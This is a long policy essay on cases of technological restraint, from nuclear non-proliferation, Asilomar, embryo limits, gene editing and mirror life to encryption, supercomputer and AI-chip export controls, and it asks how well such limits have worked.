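The agency identified a tunnel complex at Isfahan as a storage site for uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, and it was concerned about activity there in early February.

A memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 would have required Iran to at least dilute the uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Dilution reverses enrichment by mixing uranium-238 back in. Fighting resumed on 8 July. By November, Iran was sending a nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands, as The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future* reported. Iran wanted the United States to lift its sanctions and naval blockade before talks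 began. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called some of the conditions "outrageous and ridiculous", according to Reuters' *Iran defends two-day proposal for peace talks after US rejects conditions* (2026).

At the agency's board meeting on 19 November, its head, Rafael Grossi, said that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to visiting the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption confused cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

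Najafi has a point about June 2025, when bombing prevented an inspection due the same day. The argument is a weaker explanation for the 17 months without access. Iran may fear that new information about its sites would help its enemies choose targets, but its safeguards agreement has no provision for suspending inspections.

The strikes probably slowed Iran's production of weapons material, but they also made its breakout time impossible to calculate with any confidence. Before June 2025, outsiders knew how much uranium Iran had declared and roughly how many centrifuges it was running. Now they don't know how much of that uranium Iran can reach or how many centrifuges survived. A small hidden plant would be more dangerous than it would have been in 2015, because uranium enriched to 60 percent needs only the last 3 percent of the enrichment work to reach weapons grade.

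### Nine nuclear-armed countries

In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. South Africa built a few bombs, dismantled them and then joined the treaty in 1991.

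That is a much better outcome than Kennedy feared, but the treaty doesn't fully explain it. Germany and Japan, for instance, had American protection and would have put their alliances at risk by building a bomb. Nuclear weapons are also expensive. The gap between Kennedy's numbers and nine is only a loose measure of success, since he was describing a possibility rather than making a careful forecast. The treaty probably helped by letting neighbours promise restraint together and check on one another, which made it less risky for each to forgo the bomb.

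North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors' samples indicated that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It refused the further inspections that the inspectors asked for. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for several years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006 and showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant in 2010.

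The treaty lets any member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A government can therefore acquire equipment and expertise as a member and then withdraw. Inspectors had found the discrepancy 14 years before the test, but they could not force North Korea to comply. The agency can only refer a breach to the Security Council, whose five veto-holding members all have nuclear weapons. Even a referral can be slow. In September 2026 the European Union was still urging the board to report Iran's breach to the Council, 15 months after the board had found it.

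The inequality in the treaty also causes resentment. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, but they still have their weapons more than half a century later. In May 2026 a conference to review the treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* describes how the United States demanded wording that faulted Iran, while Iran objected to the removal of a passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Most members have still kept their commitments, so this resentment seems to have weakened the treaty less than the ease of withdrawal and the spread of enrichment technology have.

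The wars with Iran could change that. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, warns that they may discourage inspections in other countries that have some nuclear material and could build weapons but have not. It adds that Iran itself could copy North Korea by hiding part of its work until it has a weapon to reveal. Iran suffered two bombing campaigns in nine months without having built a bomb, while nobody has attacked nuclear-armed North Korea.

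## Genetic experiments that scientists agreed not to do

In 1974 a group of biologists asked for a halt to certain genetic experiments that they were among the few people able to do. No government had ordered a halt, and no accident had happened. Biologists have since helped to set limits on growing human embryos, changing the genes that children inherit, and building organisms out of mirror-image molecules.

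### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources, such as a frog gene spliced into the DNA of a bacterium. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off.

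In April 1974 Berg and a small group of other scientists met at MIT and wrote an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which appeared in *Science* that July. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes these as experiments involving animal tumour viruses and experiments that increase drug resistance or toxicity in bacteria. Other recombinant DNA work could continue, though they urged caution about some of it.

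The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. It reports that many scientists protested but everybody complied. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, but few people had the skills to do the experiments, the pause was short, and anyone who broke it would have had trouble publishing the results.

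In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the pause. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended matching the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The least risky experiments needed little more than good laboratory habits. Riskier ones needed special rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few remained off limits, including work with DNA from the most dangerous germs.

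The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976. Scientists funded by the NIH had to follow the guidelines, while companies could choose whether to. The rules also differed according to where the DNA came from, which mattered in the race to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team that used human DNA had to fly to a British military laboratory in 1978 to find a secure enough facility. Its rivals, working with the company Genentech, built the gene chemically. The strictest rules didn't apply to synthetic DNA, and Genentech's side made human insulin first.

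NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Researchers had tested some of the original fears directly. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, and DNA from a mouse tumour virus was much less infectious when carried by bacteria than the virus itself. These tests are better evidence of safety than the lack of accidents, which could have been due to the precautions.

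### Who was missing at Asilomar

Asilomar still divides opinion. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists had been making public policy in private, since they had both imposed the pause and lifted it. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study science and society, argued in 2015 that leaving these out turned a question about what sort of research people wanted into a technical question about laboratory leaks, which experts could answer by themselves.

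Berg replied that the meeting had only a few days to solve an urgent safety problem, and would probably have reached no agreement if it had tried to address every issue. The organisers had also invited journalists, whose reports helped start the public debate that critics wanted.

That argument soon reached Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory for the work. The city council imposed its own moratorium in 1976 and appointed a board of residents to study the question. After months of hearings, the board decided that the research could go ahead with a few extra safeguards. Its conclusion was close to the scientists' own, which suggests that the scientists' interests had not badly skewed the Asilomar rules. The hearings also weaken the excuse for leaving the public out, because ordinary people evidently could follow the subject. In 1978 the federal government gave non-scientists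 more seats on the committee that oversaw the guidelines.

The reply about time is convincing for a meeting in 1975 but much less so for later decades. The question of altering people came back once researchers could do it.

### The fourteenth day

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in 1978. Doctors could now keep human embryos alive in a dish, and governments had to decide what researchers could do with them. An American ethics board suggested a limit of 14 days in 1979. In Britain, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Researchers with a licence must stop studying an embryo after 14 days or when a structure called the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first.

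The primitive streak, a faint band of cells that marks where the body's axis will be, usually appears at about day 15. Before then an embryo has no nervous system. It can also still split into identical twins, so some people argue that it is not yet one individual. These facts don't prove that an embryo acquires moral importance on a particular day. People who believe it has full human rights from fertilisation thought the 14-day limit far too late, and some members of Warnock's committee opposed any research at all. Warnock wanted a number mainly because anyone can count days, while a rule based on when an embryo might feel something would have led to constant disputes.

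The limit also protected the research. In 1985 a bill to ban nearly all embryo research won a large majority in an early House of Commons vote, but it never became law. Supporters could point to a strict limit when they asked Parliament to allow research within it.

For more than thirty years the 14-day rule barely limited research, because scientists could not keep human embryos alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York, kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and ended their experiments because of the rule. The rule had begun to limit useful research, since many pregnancies fail and some birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks, when researchers can hardly ever observe embryos.

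In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many institutions follow, removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden experiments. It set no new limit, but asked national academies and funders to hold public discussions. It said review committees could consider longer experiments where the public supported them and the law allowed it.

The timing supports the cynical view that scientists respected the limit only until they could exceed it. But nobody had reported exceeding it when the guidelines changed, and the society could not repeal any country's law. In Britain, Parliament sets the limit. In November 2024 the country's fertility regulator recommended extending it to 28 days, which would also be easy to check by counting.

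Embryo models, which researchers grow from stem cells without using an egg or sperm, raise a different problem. In 2023 a team in Israel made one that resembled a 14-day embryo in many ways. The 14-day rule counts from fertilisation, which never happens in these models, so in many countries it doesn't cover them. In 2025 the stem cell society said that all such work needed oversight, and that nobody should put a model into a womb or try to grow one to the point where it could survive as a baby.

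### Genes that children would inherit

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place, and the CRISPR method made it cheap and fairly easy from 2012. Doctors can now edit a patient's blood cells to treat sickle cell disease, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. If doctors edit an embryo and a child grows from it, the change will be in nearly every cell and the child can pass it on. This is called heritable editing.

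In 2015 a UNESCO ethics committee called gene editing one of the most promising undertakings in science, but wanted doctors to use it "without enacting modifications for descendants" (UN News, 2015). Many countries already had such a rule. In 2020 the Canadian bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and found none that clearly permitted it. The United States prohibits this indirectly. Since 2015 Congress has forbidden the country's drug regulator to consider any application for such a trial, under a clause that Congress must renew every year.

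Some countries let researchers edit embryos in a dish as long as they destroy them afterwards. These countries forbid transferring an edited embryo to a womb, but IVF clinics routinely transfer embryos, and an onlooker couldn't tell that one had been edited.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. The medical case was very weak, because clinics could already safely prevent a father from passing HIV to his children. The edits also didn't match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and they may have differed from cell to cell. A third child with edited genes was born the following year.

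A court in Shenzhen found that He Jiankui had forged ethical approval documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China's rule against pregnancies from edited embryos was at the time a guideline with no serious penalty. In 2021 the country made implanting an edited embryo a crime.

Several scientists abroad knew something of He's plans, and some tried to talk him out of them, but none made them public in time. David Baltimore, who had helped to write the letter of 1974, chaired the international meeting in Hong Kong where He defended the work, and called the affair a failure of self-regulation by scientists. But the meeting's organisers also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. Berg and 17 others disagreed, and in March 2019 they asked governments to promise not to allow any heritable editing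 for a fixed period, perhaps five years.

No such agreement followed. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and two other bodies called for a ten-year moratorium. They argued that the technique was unsafe and had few good medical uses, since most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. A small number can't, for example when both parents have the same recessive disease.

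At least two American start-ups set out to develop embryo editing in the same year. One, Manhattan Genomics, was co-founded by Cathy Tie. Another, Preventive, raised about $30 million and said it would not try to create a baby unless research showed the method to be safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked at working in places with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates. The professional societies can shame a company like this or expel its scientists, but only governments can close it, and the work could go ahead if even one government allowed it.

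### Mirror life before anyone can make it

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. Its proteins are made of "left-handed" building blocks and its DNA of "right-handed" ones. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, but scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

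Some scientists wanted to make mirror cells. The US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 for work towards them (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*), and Chinese and European funders backed related projects. In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had hoped to make mirror bacteria one day, asked everyone to stop this work.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned that immune systems might barely respond to mirror bacteria, because they recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and many of the microbes that normally kill bacteria might fail for the same reason. Mirror bacteria could still feed on nutrients that have no handedness. In the worst case they would spread like an invasive species and kill a substantial fraction of plants and animals, including people. Making the bacteria dependent on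 an artificial nutrient would not be a sufficient safeguard, because somebody could fairly easily remove that dependence once the bacteria existed.

The group's recommendations covered more than the organism itself:

| Work | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards | Nobody should create them |
| Research that aims to create them | Governments should not permit it, and funders should refuse it |
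| A complete mirror genome, or all the mirror proteins a cell needs | Steps to prevent anyone making them |
| Building blocks for mirror DNA and RNA | Consider monitoring purchases |
| Mirror molecules for research and medicine | No new restrictions |
| Most work on synthetic cells of the ordinary kind | Should continue |

The group would forbid the genome and the full set of proteins as precursor capabilities, because of what they could lead to. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, told BBC Science Focus in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that drawing a line just before the final bad outcome is unwise, since crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk. He also thinks this case is easier than most, because mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful. Mirror drugs, for instance, may last longer because the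 body can't easily break them down.

Official bodies have mostly accepted that division. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025) summarises a government roundtable whose participants wanted a clear distinction between mirror components and anything able to copy itself. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that mirror molecules are "not a focus of concern".

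The mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that builds proteins in a cell, is the hard case. It could make mirror proteins for medicine much more cheaply than chemists can, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, would prefer that nobody made one, but told Ireland he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. That condition would be hard to enforce once many laboratories had mirror ribosomes. At a September 2025 workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker thought the ribosome might be a red line, while others pointed out that big technical obstacles would remain even after someone made one.

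Scientists also disagree about the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. His point about immune responses matters more than the one about antibiotics, because the worst predictions depend on immune systems failing, and nobody could treat every wild plant and animal with antibiotics. Fady's organisation is offering grants to test immune responses with mirror molecules, which wouldn't require building a mirror organism.

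By late 2026 the refusal consisted mainly of statements and funding decisions. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and several American funders said they would not fund attempts to create mirror life. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board asked for a global forum to define red lines. Others have suggested a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention, or a legal limit on how much of a mirror genome a company may sell.

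The firmest decision so far is the U.S. government's ban on federal funding for creating mirror organisms, set out in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. An institution that breaks the policy can lose its current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Mirror organisms appear only in a footnote to a much wider ban on making germs more dangerous, and the policy doesn't mention mirror genomes or ribosomes. Because it covers research with a "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome, a reviewer might decide that the policy covers some precursors, but a scientist could not be sure in advance.

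Privately funded work remains legal, but institutions with federal life-science grants must report dangerous projects that others fund. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the policy, reports that no government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September. It also quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported tighter rules and thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict.

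One country's refusal would not be enough if a single escaped organism could spread worldwide. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work, and that the United States should start by engaging other scientific powers, above all China. The July policy may make that harder, because it also ends federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", including China. Diplomats can still talk, but scientists in the two countries will have fewer joint projects where they can learn what the other side is doing.

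## Export limits on encryption and fast computers: numerical lines that aged

In the 1990s, American software companies could tell whether an encryption program would be easy to sell abroad by checking how many bits its key had. This was simpler than judging whether a biology project carries a "substantial risk" of leading to a mirror organism, which reviewers may disagree about.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. A machine that could try all of them in one second would need about 18 hours to try every 56-bit key, and about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

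### Short keys for foreign customers

The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed an arms-export licence to sell it abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted foreign communications and wanted to keep reading them. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for mass-market software if its keys had no more than 40 bits. Like the power limit on laser pointers, this limit was based on capability and was easy to check.

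Companies responded by making two versions of their products. Microsoft's *Cryptography Export Restrictions* gives the example of a mail program with 128-bit keys in one version and 40-bit or 56-bit keys in the version for export. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, also had strong and weak editions. Americans had to confirm where they lived before downloading the strong edition, and many took the weak one because it was less trouble.

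In August 1995 a French computer scientist, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to break a message encrypted with Netscape's 40-bit export version in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

The government began to allow 56-bit keys that year, but only for companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government announced it would drop the key-recovery condition. By the time companies could freely export 56-bit encryption, a fairly modest organisation could break it.

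### Source code in books

Software is also hard to keep inside a country because copying it is free. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years. Nobody could have recalled the copies by the time prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

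The rules treated printed code differently from software. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could export a textbook containing encryption code but not a floppy disk with the same code. In 1997 PGP's makers legally exported the source code of a new version in print, and volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild the program.

Karn sued over the disk and lost in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success with his own suit. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in May 1999 an appeals court ruled two to one that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment. The court then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing took place.

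From January 2000, companies could export consumer encryption with keys of any length after a single review, except to a few embargoed countries. The courts were part of the reason, but online shops also needed strong encryption, and American companies were losing sales to foreign rivals. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Officials had also tried "key escrow", in which an approved third party would hold a spare key to every device, but New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* concludes that the evidence against such schemes was overwhelming by 1997.

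The government abandoned the limit on key length instead of raising it again. No limit could have satisfied both sides, because keys long enough to protect a bank's customers would have been too long for the NSA to break.

### Weak keys left in web servers

Some web servers kept accepting export-grade keys long after the law stopped requiring them. Benton's *Today’s Internet users are still being hurt by ’90s-era US encryption policies* describes how deeply the old rules were embedded in the web's technology.

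Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe an attack called Logjam that they discovered in 2015. It exploits a step in which a browser and a website agree on a secret key by doing arithmetic with a large prime number. Export-grade versions used a prime of only 512 bits. (These numbers have to be much longer than ordinary keys, because attackers have faster methods than trying every possibility.)

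The attacker sits between the browser and the website and changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. If the server still supports it, the server replies with a 512-bit prime. The browser accepts the reply because it looks like an ordinary reply with a short prime. The attacker then works out the secret and can read the connection.

Most of the work in the last step depends only on the prime, so after a week of preparation for one prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* reports that 82 percent of vulnerable servers used the same prime, so one week's work exposed 7 percent of the secure sites among the web's million most popular. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes. In a slide for other researchers, Bhargavan warned that obsolete cryptography can cause harm decades later.

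### Computer speed limits, 1996 to 2006

One might have expected limits on exporting fast computers to last longer than limits on encryption, because a supercomputer, unlike source code, could not be copied by scanning a book. The United States wanted to keep these machines from foreign weapons designers and codebreakers.

The rules measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The basic score for a processor was its rate of operations multiplied by (1/3 + word length/96), where word length is the number of bits in each number it handles. A processor that did a billion operations a second scored 1,000 MTOPS if the numbers were 64 bits long and 667 if they were 32 bits long. Another formula combined the scores of several processors.

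Limits varied by country. The table gives the speed of the fastest computers that civilian buyers in "Tier 3" countries, which included China, India and Russia, could import without an individual licence.

| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| August 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| March 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
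| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) |

The export limit on computer speed rose twelvefold in the year and a half after July 1999, as ordinary processors got faster. A 1999 Apple advertisement showed the company's new desktop computer surrounded by tanks, because the machine was fast enough to face export restrictions. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Federal Register, 2000) describes a policy of reviewing the limit every six months to keep up with faster processors.

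These reviews kept the rule from blocking sales of office computers, but they tied it to what was on the market rather than to the danger the computers posed. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* records complaints that officials had not properly explained what the last several increases meant for national security. A computer that could help a weapons designer in 1999 was just as helpful in 2001, but by then the designer could buy one almost anywhere.

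The measure was also becoming less useful. Engineers could link ordinary computers, each below the export limit, into a cluster that did a supercomputer's work. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), MTOPS scores were difficult to calculate and no longer ranked computers well. The replacement formula counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, which are specialised for long lists of numbers, by 0.9 and the speed of other processors by 0.3. Clusters of ordinary machines therefore score much lower. In effect, the government stopped trying to control such clusters and concentrated on a small class of high-end computers that few companies made.

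### AI chips designed to fit the rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the specialised chips that developers use to train large AI models. This line was input-based, because the chips matter for the AI that people can build with them.

The rule applied to chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The second limit was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and other chips, which affects how well thousands of chips can train one model together.

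Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept the processors as they were and slowed the links.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Under the October 2022 rule | Under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Legal | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Legal | Restricted |
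| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Legal |

The H800 chip's processing score was more than three times the limit, but it was still legal to export. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, the models that made it famous (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a limit on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area. Without that limit, a buyer could have replaced one large restricted chip with several small ones.

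The revised restrictions began at a score of 2,400 for less dense chips. Nvidia then released the H20, which scored 2,368. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, but it had faster memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model. The score mostly measured arithmetic speed, so Nvidia could stay under the limit by reducing that speed while keeping the memory fast.

The US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and reversed course that summer. In January 2026 it went further and agreed to consider exports of chips with scores up to 21,000 case by case, which covered Nvidia's H200. For these exports, a laboratory in the United States had to test samples of the chips, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers received. Buyers also had to prevent unauthorised people from using the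 chips remotely.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smugglers have to move chips physically, but they can move many at once. A report by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes one order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, and the arrest of three people in Singapore over servers worth $390 million. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade records often disagree, but a gap this large is unusual.

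Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, so the low end is well supported. The higher figures depend on how much smuggling went undetected.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a rule against this that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply an overseas data centre if they know it will give a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going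 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that someone will divert them. (It calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, as a presidential order requires, so the term there has nothing to do with AI that exceeds humans.)

The threshold for a significant amount is a combined processing score of 12 million, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than developers use to train the largest models. Data centres linked to work as one count together, which stops a customer from splitting a job to stay under the limit. But this number will age as well, since about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips are enough to reach it.

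The November rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. The rule therefore depends on use as well as on a number, and use will be harder to check. A data centre operator can easily count the chips a customer rents but may not know what the customer is computing on them.

Finished models raise the copying problem again, since a model's weights are a file. A framework issued in January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before its main obligations took effect. The government later sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned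 the models off for everyone.

### Whether the chip controls have bought time

Defenders of the controls can accept that they leak and still argue that they may hold a rival back for some years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the weakness of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is evidence that the controls are working. It calculates that buying three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

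The best recent figures support them on hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. On this estimate, all the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would equal less than two weeks of Nvidia's 2026 production. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

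Much of Huawei's difficulty comes from controls on the things needed to make chips. Its manufacturer can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only one company makes, and Huawei is short of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. These controls have probably been more effective than the limits on finished chips, because a printing machine the size of a bus is much harder to smuggle than a server. They may not explain all of Huawei's gap with Nvidia, which was already far ahead in 2022. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* lists poor software for Chinese chips as another cause.

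The gap in chips has not produced an equally large gap in models. DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025 and roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then only months old, on several tests of mathematics and coding. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Better training methods let developers do more with the same chips, and a company short of chips has a strong reason to look for such methods.

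R1 is weaker evidence against the present controls than it seems, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which the first version of the rule allowed. A shortage of chips also limits how many people can use a model and how many experiments its developers can run, and test scores don't measure either. The controls have very probably left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. It is much less certain how many months they have delayed its AI development, since nobody can observe the models that Chinese companies would have built with more chips.

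## What surveys of restrained technologies can and cannot show

Nobody can observe what people would have built without restraint, and this affects every claim about restraint, including claims about the chip controls. Two research projects have nevertheless collected cases in which people passed up a technology, partly to learn whether people could do the same with AI.

### Two collections of cases

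Researchers at AI Impacts brainstorm, ask people and read to find technologies that somebody gave up for other people's sake. They then choose a promising case and work through a fixed set of questions about it. Their *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they have investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials) and eleven plausible ones they haven't, such as airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

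Matthijs Maas's collection is larger and has looser criteria, covering technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned for any reason. Maas counted about 160 candidates, many of which still needed much more research, and scored them subjectively on how strong the restraint was and how well the case might transfer to AGI. The examples in his essay for Verfassungsblog include a Soviet plan for an early internet, French hovertrains, and the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

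### What three refusals cost

Jeffrey Heninger wrote all three AI Impacts studies. The first, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), looks at a kind of geoengineering that no country has tried, which would put fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Heninger estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

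Until 2006 even publishing papers about geoengineering was taboo, and only one or two appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Researchers planned two outdoor experiments after 2010, but neither happened. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Because nobody had tested the method, governments were unwilling to use it.

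The study of nuclear power, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compares four countries. France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy closed all four of its plants after a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided to close its own after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan. The United States never banned nuclear power, but it tightened its safety rules so much that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

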